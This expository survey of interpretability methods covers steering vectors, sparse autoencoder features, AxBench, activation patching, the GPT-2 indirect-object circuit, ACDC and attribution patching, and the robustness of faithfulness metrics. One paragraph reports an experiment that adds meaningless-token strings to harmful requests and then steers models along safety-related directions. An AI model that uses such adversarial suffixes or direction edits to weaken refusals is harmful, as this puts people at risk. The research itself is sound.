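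Descriptions of a feature's outputs can also help find inputs that activate it. Some features of sparse autoencoders seem "dead" because no text in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output descriptions and tokens of 1,850 such features to write prompts for them, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the neuron blocks. Most of the successes needed only one token after the start-of-text marker. A feature that responds to such an unusual prompt isn't dead, but it may still play no part in processing ordinary text.

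### Steering with a direction

TCAV measures the effect of an infinitely small step along a vector. Steering takes a large step and lets the model write. The usual vector in language models is the difference of means. At a chosen layer, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the residual stream at each position:

new h = h + α · n · v

Here v is the vector scaled to length 1, n is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength. If n is 100 and α is 0.25, the added vector has length 25. Subtracting the vector should push the model towards the opposite of the concept.

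Steering with a sparse autoencoder looks different but amounts to much the same thing. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow a common procedure in which the autoencoder rewrites the activation, the researcher sets one feature to a fixed strength c, and the decoder rebuilds the vector. They then add back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the edited feature cancels out, which leaves

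new h = h + (c − z) · d

where z is the feature's original strength and d its direction. The two methods therefore differ mainly in where the direction comes from. The researcher chooses the concept for a difference of means, while an autoencoder learns its directions without labels and someone has to find out afterwards what they do.

The strength of an intervention is hard to set. If it is too weak, nothing changes, and if it is too strong, the model repeats itself or ignores the question. A method can therefore look good or bad depending on the strength chosen, and a fair comparison has to penalise repetitive or irrelevant text as well as reward text that expresses the concept.

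### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark to compare the methods directly. It has two parts. In detection, a method has to distinguish text that contains a concept from text that doesn't. In steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method tries to bring in a concept, such as baseball. A judge model, GPT-4o, rates each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

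score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A reply scores 0 if any rating is 0, as when it is fluent and about baseball but does not address the instruction.

| Task | Ranking in AxBench |
|---|---|
| Detection | Methods that use activations, such as difference of means, did best; sparse autoencoders were not competitive |
| Steering | Prompting did best, followed by finetuning; sparse autoencoders were not competitive |

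Prompting here means having another model write an instruction to include the concept. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept from examples and was competitive on both tasks.

The ranking shows which method works best for someone who only wants a model to mention baseball, but it is weaker evidence about explanations. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage, and that a successful prompt doesn't show which activations carry the concept. The poor result for autoencoders matters more for explanations, because people had claimed that autoencoder features were both interpretable and useful for control.

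Jørgensen and Hansen think that AxBench underrated autoencoders by relying on labels that language models had written from the text that activated each feature. They labelled features in Google's Gemma 2 themselves, using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. For each feature, they found the tag that best matched the posts on which the feature was often active. They then kept the features that were likely to affect the output, according to a separate measure, and took the 50 best matches. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used the same strength for all features.

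Jørgensen and Hansen's autoencoder features steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights, but less well than prompting. So at least some of the features' weak performance in AxBench came from the labels and the choice of steering strength. But Jørgensen and Hansen also made the task easier by starting with the features and keeping only the concepts that had a promising one, whereas AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether the method can produce it. Their result shows that some autoencoder features steer well, but not how often an autoencoder has a good feature for a concept somebody needs.

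### A thousand concept vectors

Difference-of-means vectors used to require hand-collected examples for every concept. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, October 2026) removed this requirement by having language models write the examples. For each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, the models wrote 1,000 stories per side in five languages. Each story shares its characters and setting with one written for the opposite concept, so the difference of means should cancel whatever the two have in common. The stories cost about $500 in total.

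The vectors classified stories well with far fewer examples than their directions needed to stabilize. With eight stories per side, the median AUROC on new stories (the chance that a random story from the concept's side scores higher than one from the opposite side) was 0.81–0.93. Yet two vectors built from different sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39–0.47. With 500 stories per side, the cosine rose to more than 0.99. An analyst who judged a vector only by its classification accuracy could therefore stop adding stories far too early and steer with a direction that is mostly noise.

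Scherbakov and colleagues tested steering on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which have 8–9 billion parameters. They wrote 24 neutral prompts for each of 1,035 pairs, added the vector while the model wrote its reply, and scored the replies much as AxBench does. They tried strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 at each layer in the middle third of the network. At the best layer and strength, the average score out of 2 was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma.

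Stronger steering brought out more of the concept but made replies less fluent and less relevant. When the researchers subtracted the vector at a strength of 0.5, 47% of Qwen's replies were highly repetitive, compared with 1.9% of Gemma's. Some readable replies also failed to address the request. When Llama was steered towards formality and asked whether trying a new food is fun or awful, it replied that this was essential for checking that the food met the required standards. When steered towards terseness, it refused to help a user understand an office policy.

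A vector built from stories could just capture the words that one side uses more. For ten pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced each side's 30 most distinctive words with neutral ones and recalculated the vectors in Qwen. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94–0.98 with the originals, but the one for "utilitarian push" fell to 0.78. Most of these vectors therefore don't depend on a few distinctive words, although many less distinctive ones could still contribute.

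Among more than a thousand vectors, many are bound to be similar. In Qwen, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference, while its median cosine with all the others is 0.163. To test whether such similar vectors are different directions or noisy copies of the same one, the researchers split each concept's stories in half and built a vector from each half. The distance between these two vectors measures the noise. They compared it with the distance to the nearest other concept, measured between halves so that shared noise couldn't make the concepts look closer than they are.

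Scherbakov and colleagues measured the distance between two concept vectors by the sine of the angle between them, √(1 − cosine²). For warmth and empathy this is √(1 − 0.943²) ≈ 0.33. Vectors for the same concept made from two halves of the stories have a typical cosine of 0.994, which puts them about 0.11 apart, and vectors from the full set would have less noise. After correcting for this, they found that the distance from every concept to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise in all three models.

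This shows that the directions are distinct, but not that steering can change one concept without changing the other. A step along the warmth vector moves the activation 94% as far along the empathy vector. The judge scored each reply only for the concept the researchers were steering towards, so a warmth vector that increased empathy as much as warmth would have scored as well as one that increased only warmth. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a strong reading for one concept may come from a correlated one.

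### Whether the model normally uses the direction

Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but the model may produce the same behaviour by other means without the intervention. Adding a long vector can also disturb the model for reasons that have little to do with the vector's label. Comparing the vector with random ones helps to rule out this kind of disturbance. Scherbakov and colleagues steered models away from safety-related directions during an attack that adds a string of meaningless tokens to a harmful request. In Qwen, this reduced the score for harmful compliance from 0.527 to 0.079, but random directions also reduced it to 0.377, about a third of the full effect. In Llama, the safety-related directions reduced the score from 0.340 to 0.201, while random directions made almost no difference (0.332).

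Removing a feature tests whether the model depends on it. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small and found features that responded strongly to particular names. The model had to complete sentences about two people with the right name. Removing these features reduced the right name's lead over the other name by 0.7 logits, from an average of 3.73. With fifteen of them removed together, the model still scored the right name higher on 98% of prompts. More selective features tended to have less effect (r = −0.56). This is a small experiment by one researcher, but it shows that a feature can influence an answer the model would get right without it.

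Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping activations can mislead when the swap covers only one direction within a layer, even though swapping seems safer than adding a vector, since the new values come from a real input. Methods such as distributed alignment search train that direction so that swapping along it has the expected effect on the output. The trained direction may be a mixture of one direction that carries the information but has no effect on the output and another that could affect the output but never varies.

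An example is a network with three neurons, whose activations on an input number x are (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the output equals x. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, so the network uses only the third. When x = 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Replacing them with the activations from x = 5 gives (5, 0, 5).

| Direction swapped | Activations after the swap | Output |
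|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mixture of the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The mixture transfers the answer perfectly, although the network uses neither of its parts. The activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along the mixture is (2, 2, 0). The swap therefore uses the information in the first neuron to set the second to 2, a value that no input produces. Trying more inputs would not reveal the problem, because the mixture works for every pair. Ablation doesn't reveal it either, because removing the mixture's component from (5, 0, 5) leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to 0 as if the network had depended on that direction. The problem is detectable because the second neuron takes values it never has in normal use.

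Several of the researchers who later built AxBench argued in a 2024 reply that even explanations most people would accept can count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions Makelov and colleagues had found in practice came from how they had trained and tested their directions. Both sides can agree that swapping along the mixture changes the output, but they disagree about whether a pathway that is active only under intervention is part of the explanation. Someone who wants to control the network can use such a pathway, but it can't explain the network's answers to ordinary inputs if none of those inputs activates the second neuron.

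## Finding a circuit by intervening on a model's components

The idea of a circuit comes from research on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that features connected by weights form circuits, and that people can read a circuit's algorithm from the weights.

One example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects curves in one orientation. It gets part of its input from simpler curve detectors, each connected to it by a 5 × 5 grid of weights. When the simpler detector has the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid trace out the curve, so short pieces of curve that line up activate the neuron. When the simpler detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the same line are negative. To test this reading, the researchers set the weights by hand to match it, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals, though many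 smaller weights remained unexplained.

Polysemantic neurons make this kind of reading much harder. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, there are in effect 25 connections to explain. Olah and colleagues gave the cat-and-car neuron as an example of a polysemantic neuron, but Cammarata now interprets it differently.

Language models add another difficulty because the positions an attention head copies from depend on the text. Researchers therefore mostly run the model, change some of its activations and measure the effect on the output. They usually study attention heads and neuron blocks, but a circuit can also consist of features that a second network has learned.

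### Removing and restoring a component

The method needs two prompts that differ only in what the researcher wants to study. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the example of verb agreement. A model should predict "are" after the clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", and "is" after the corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet". The output measure could be the score for "are" minus the score for "is".

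In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one of two prompts but replaces a component's activation with its activation from the other, as Huang and colleagues did with neurons. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe swaps in both directions. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run removes the component's information and tests whether the model needs it. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run restores that information and tests whether the component is enough to bring back the answer.

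The two tests can disagree. Suppose two heads each carry the information that "keys" is plural, and the model needs only one of them. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, but restoring either one brings back "are". If the model needs both heads, removing either one makes the answer wrong, and restoring only one doesn't bring back "are".

Activation patching also combines two kinds of effect. A head can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate them. To measure how head h directly affects a later component r, they

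1. run both prompts and save all the activations;
2. run the original prompt again with h set to its activation from the other prompt and all other heads held at their original values, and save the input that r would receive;
3. run the original prompt once more with that input given to r, and let everything after r respond normally.

If M is the output measure, the effect of the connection is

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the connection replaced)

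When r is the final residual stream, this gives the head's direct effect on the logits. When r is another head, it shows how the first head influences the second, so a researcher can trace a computation backwards from the output.

### Twenty-six heads that complete a sentence

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure gives this answer: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

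They generated prompts from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The circuit they proposed has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. The table numbers the layers from 0 to 11.

| Group | Heads | Layers | Role in the example |
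|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | 2, 4 | At "went", record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0, 3 | At the second "John", record where the first one was |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | Supply the same information, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | At the last word, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
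| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9–11 | Take over if someone removes the name movers |

Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with the one it made on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Replacing three of them lowered the logit difference sharply, and replacing two others raised it.

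A head's attention weights add up to 1 and show how much it copies from each position. The three helpful heads gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.59. The researchers tested whether these heads copy names in general by using their parameters to calculate what each would output if it gave all its attention to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two harmful heads also attend to names but lower those names' scores. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

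The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Using path patching, they found four earlier heads that affect where the name movers attend. When they replaced the contributions of these four heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

These heads might pass on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To find out, the researchers copied the heads' outputs from altered prompts, in which the names were different, the positions of the two names were swapped, or both. The results fit a simple sum:

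logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

"Position" is 1 when the position information is correct and −1 when it is reversed. "Name" is 1 when the name information is correct, 0 when it concerns an unrelated name and −1 when it is reversed. With only the position reversed, the formula predicts −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The model then rated "John" as more likely, even though the S-inhibition heads still carried the right name. This shows that the heads work mainly by transmitting a position in the sentence.

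Tracing back one more step led to four heads that are active at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John" and two to the word after it. Copying in their outputs from prompts with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same with the S-inhibition heads. Copying them from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. This is good evidence that the position information comes from these heads. The evidence is weaker for the other three heads in the duplicate token and induction groups, because their attention patterns are less clear.

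### Induction heads on a repeated sequence

Induction heads normally continue repeated sequences, as in the small transformers that Elhage and colleagues studied. A short example comes from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The prompt is "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the model should continue with "ley". The surname takes up two tokens:

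Vernon | Durs | ley | and | Petunia | Durs

A previous token head marks "ley" as following "Durs", so when "Durs" appears again, an induction head can attend to "ley" and raise its score as the next token. This works even if "Dursley" never appeared in the training data.

The mechanism doesn't depend on meaning, so researchers can test it on random text. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a sequence of 100 random tokens, followed by the same sequence. During the repeat, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's score. Two of the four heads in the induction group clearly did both.

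But these induction heads have a different function in the names task. In the example sentence, "went" follows the first "John", so ordinary induction at the second "John" would raise the score of "went". The S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens. Testing the induction heads only on random tokens would have given a correct description of them that left out their role in this task.

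### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Even if every role in the table is right, the circuit could lack important heads or contain unnecessary ones. Wang and colleagues set three criteria to check for this. In these criteria, F is the average logit difference, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without a set of heads K.

| Criterion | What they measured | Result |
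|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\|, which should be small | 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of 3.56 |
| Completeness | \|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)\|, which should be small for every K in the circuit | Small for random sets and whole groups, but up to 3.09 for sets found by search |
| Minimality | The change in F from removing one head after removing some set K, which should be large for at least one K | At least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

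To remove a head, they replaced its activation with the average over sentences that each contain three different names. They did not set the activation to zero because later components may rely on the head's usual output. They also did not average over the task's own prompts, because that average would still carry the information that one name occurs twice.

The 87% applies only to attention heads. All the neuron blocks stayed in place. When the researchers removed every neuron block after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning the wrong name got a higher logit than the right one. The circuit therefore shows which heads move information between words, but it leaves out the processing at each word.

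The backup heads show why a circuit needs to be tested for more than faithfulness. When the researchers removed all three name movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that this backup behavior comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, but it failed the completeness test even for random sets of heads.

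The full circuit did not pass every completeness test either. A search for the most damaging sets of heads found some whose removal left the model and the circuit 3.09 apart in logit difference, nearly as much as the entire logit difference. These sets included heads from several groups, so the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

A head's result on the minimality test depends on which other heads are absent. Removing one S-inhibition head can lower the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24 when the other three are already removed. For two of the backup heads, the largest reported change is from 0.45 to 0.41.

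They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" should make it answer "John" more often. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something to someone, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

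### A common scale for faithfulness

Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, as in the 87%, has a drawback. A model may still slightly prefer the right answer on corrupted prompts, and a circuit with no connections at all would then get some credit. Hanna and colleagues therefore subtract the corrupted score:

circuit faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

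The circuit's score comes from running the clean prompt with every connection outside the circuit set to its value on the corrupted prompt. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, 0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 for the circuit. All the numbers are invented. The faithfulness is

(2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8

Dividing the circuit's score by the full model's would have given 2.5 / 3.0 ≈ 0.83. An empty circuit scores 0 on the new scale but would get 0.17 by simple division. Faithfulness can exceed 1. If the circuit left out heads that lower the score of the right answer and reached 3.2, its faithfulness would be 1.08. A value near 1 means that the circuit's score is close to the model's, so values above 1 aren't better. The result also depends on the prompts and on how the researcher removes the other connections.

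### Pruning one connection at a time

Wang and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to find 26 heads in a small model. Conmy and colleagues noticed that most circuit studies follow the same three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and an output measure; decide how finely to divide the model; and patch components until they have removed everything unnecessary. The algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the last step.

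ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them. Because every component adds to the residual stream, each node has an edge to every node in later layers. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges one by one, replacing the activation on each edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. If a replacement increases the distance between the graph's predictions and the full model's by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes that edge. The distance is usually the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same.

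Suppose τ is 0.05 and the remaining graph has a divergence of 0.10 from the full model. ACDC would remove an edge whose replacement raises the divergence to 0.12 and keep one whose replacement raises it to 0.18. The threshold applies to each deletion separately, so ten deletions that each add 0.02 would add 0.2 in total. The order in which ACDC tests edges also matters. If two edges carry the same information, deleting the first has little effect while the second remains, but deleting the second would then break the behaviour, so ACDC would keep whichever edge it tests last. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation.

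Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that people had already explained, such as completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. On that task, ACDC selected 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which the earlier manual study had also found. On the names task, ACDC missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small, because removing a harmful component does not make performance worse. The results also depended heavily on the output measure and the replacement values. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly with values from corrupted inputs.

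The main drawback is that every edge requires its own run of the model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and larger models have more edges and take longer to run.

### Estimating every connection at once

Gradients offer a much faster estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use them in edge attribution patching (EAP). If an edge carries activation z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of replacing it is

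estimated change = (z′ − z) · gradient

where the gradient shows how quickly the output measure changes with the activation on that edge in the clean run. For example, if the activation falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated change is −0.8. Two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to score every edge. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.

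The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line between the two activations, which is often untrue. On a task about completing documentation for computer code, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates were only weakly related to the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and about twice as large. Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP's circuits were closer than ACDC's to the ones people had found. Poor estimates can still give a good selection of edges, possibly because choosing edges requires only a rough ranking. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

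EAP gives an edge a score of zero whenever the gradient is zero, even if the edge matters. Consider a network whose output equals its input z up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher. If z is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, replacing the clean value with the corrupted one lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the output is flat at z = 3, so EAP scores the edge zero. Using KL divergence from the clean output as the metric causes the same problem for every edge, because the divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, where its gradient is zero.

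Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one. With five steps, the inputs in this example are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated change is

(0 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.6

This estimate no longer makes the edge look irrelevant, and more steps would bring it closer to the true value of −1. Using five steps makes the method about five times slower than EAP.

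On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and on many they were more faithful. Circuits based on measured effects were sometimes more faithful than either. Hanna and colleagues also found that an EAP circuit could contain most of the components in a manually found circuit and still be less faithful than the overlap would suggest, since a missing edge can matter a lot even when nearly all the others are right.

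These algorithms find connections but don't explain them. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies such methods to a language model that is not a transformer, describes this as their major downside. A person still has to work out the explanation, as Wang and colleagues did for each group of heads.

### Animacy in four models

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used these tools to test whether language models have a circuit for distinguishing people from inanimate things. "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, such as a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" should continue with something like a light. Only the verb differs, so the two can serve as the clean and corrupted prompts.

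No single word is the right answer, so the output measure is the average logit of 400–450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of other nouns. A model succeeds on a pair if this difference is positive for the first sentence and negative for the second. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B succeeded on 45–50% of 9,532 pairs. The researchers kept only the successful pairs, so their circuits describe how the models succeed but not why they fail on the rest.

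For each model, they ran EAP-IG on 500 pairs that the model separated clearly, and used the remaining successful pairs for evaluation. They then looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. It contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and 7–13% in the other models. In a graph with 32,491 edges, 7% would be about 2,300 edges, too many for anyone to easily assign a role to each.

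Faithfulness here is an average of the values for each pair, so pairs that the model barely distinguishes influence it heavily. If the clean and corrupted scores differ by only 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the circuit's score changes that pair's faithfulness by 1.

Several checks support the circuits. Random sets with the same number of edges were 86–94 percentage points less faithful. Repeating the search with other samples of pairs gave largely the same edges. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges from the full model reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models, while removing other sets of 20 reduced it much less. The researchers also deleted each circuit and searched again, but found no strong backup circuit.

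Punzo and colleagues learned less about what the components do. The first neuron block was among the most important components in every model, and information about the verb was already present there. But this block contributed little directly to the preference for people, which came mostly from later blocks. The attention patterns were almost the same for both sentences in a pair, so the difference seems to come from what the heads copy rather than where they copy it from. The researchers call this account preliminary and have not identified the features involved.

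They also tested whether each circuit still worked on related tasks. They used sentences from another dataset, asked for names of people and things instead of common nouns, and then made both changes together. The table shows how often the answer was right.

| Model | Circuit, new sentences | Circuit, names as answers | Circuit, both changes | Full model, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
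| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

With both changes, every circuit did far worse than the full model, so other parts of the model must contribute to those answers. The scores on new sentences are hard to interpret because the right answer always appears to be a person. A circuit that ignores the verb could therefore score well if it has a constant bias towards people, or badly if it has the opposite bias. That might explain why GPT-2 small's circuit scored 95% in one test and 5% in another. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a circuit for this task in each model, but not a general circuit for animacy.

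## Whether a circuit holds under other prompts, ablations and metrics

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the names task keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. To get that figure, they chose which prompts to use, what to put in place of the heads outside the circuit and how to average the results. Someone else could reasonably choose differently and test the same 26 heads again.

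### Changing the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. The studies differed in whether they removed whole components or single connections, whether they replaced the removed activations with averages or with activations from a different prompt, and whether they did this at every position in the text.

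Invented numbers show how such a choice can move a score. In the earlier example of circuit faithfulness, the logit difference was 3.0 on the clean prompt, 0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 for the circuit, which gave 0.8. Suppose the researcher now fills the gaps with averages. The fully ablated model scores 1.2 and the circuit scores 2.1, so the faithfulness is

(2.1 − 1.2) / (3.0 − 1.2) = 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5

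The model and the circuit haven't changed. If the researcher divided the circuit's score by the full model's, as Wang and colleagues did, the same change in ablation would lower the result from 0.83 to 0.7, so the formula affects how serious the drop looks.

Miller and colleagues used simple division when they retested the names circuit.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
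| Remove single connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though for single connections the difference could be due to chance |
| Ablate at every position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the average activations from more prompts | Higher |

When researchers remove whole heads, each head left in the circuit still sends its output to every later component, including those the circuit doesn't connect it to. Removing individual connections prevents this. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its connections and positions, so the closest test of their claim removes individual connections at specific positions. The median score in that test was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

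Some of these differences arise because the ablation helps to define the task. Setting activations to zero removes everything they carry, including the information that a name should come next, so to pass the test, a circuit must include the components that work this out. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Those positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit needs the connection when the ablation uses zeros but not when it uses activations from another prompt. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until one specifies how to ablate the rest of the model.

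A replacement can also push the model towards a wrong answer. In one of the seven studies, Nanda and colleagues studied how Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. When Miller and colleagues replaced the activations outside the circuit with ones from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, far lower than with average activations, because the replacements supplied evidence for the other sport. The original study aimed to find where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have found the full circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

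### What an average can hide

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on the first and 3 on the second. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Dividing first gives scores of 50% and 300%, which average 175%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the score for the names circuit was substantially higher.

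The example also shows how a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on either prompt. For the names circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores that extreme can occur when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, and we can learn little about the circuit from them. The wide spread among ordinary prompts is more worrying. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have similar scores across prompts, since otherwise its good average may come partly from errors that cancel out.

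Some of the spread was systematic. Scores for how well the circuit reproduces the model were higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" and then repeat "John" than on those that begin "When Mary and John", a difference a person would hardly notice.

### Changing the wording of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested larger changes of this kind. They used four tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, saying which object is in which box, adding numbers and continuing a repeated sequence. They wrote several variants of each task, 32 in all, that changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. For example, a variant of the names task might involve three people instead of two, or use single letters instead of names.

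They ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts from each variant, kept the top 5% of the model's edges, and tested the resulting circuit on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the one found on the variant being tested, by more than chance could explain. The table combines the results for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

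| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. A failure in this table can be small, because the criterion only rules out chance, but some failures were large. In Qwen, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth.

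Researchers usually search for one circuit per dataset, which can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing addition and box prompts in equal numbers and searching for a single circuit in Llama.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

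The circuit from the mixture is largely the addition and box circuits combined, with 15% of its edges appearing only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 28% in both. Its faithfulness is at least as high as that of either circuit, so a researcher relying on that score could mistake it for a single procedure.

EAP-IG scores every edge on every prompt, and the usual method averages these scores over all the prompts. Rai and colleagues instead use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts that have similar high-scoring edges, and then find a separate circuit for each group. When a dataset mixed two tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task.

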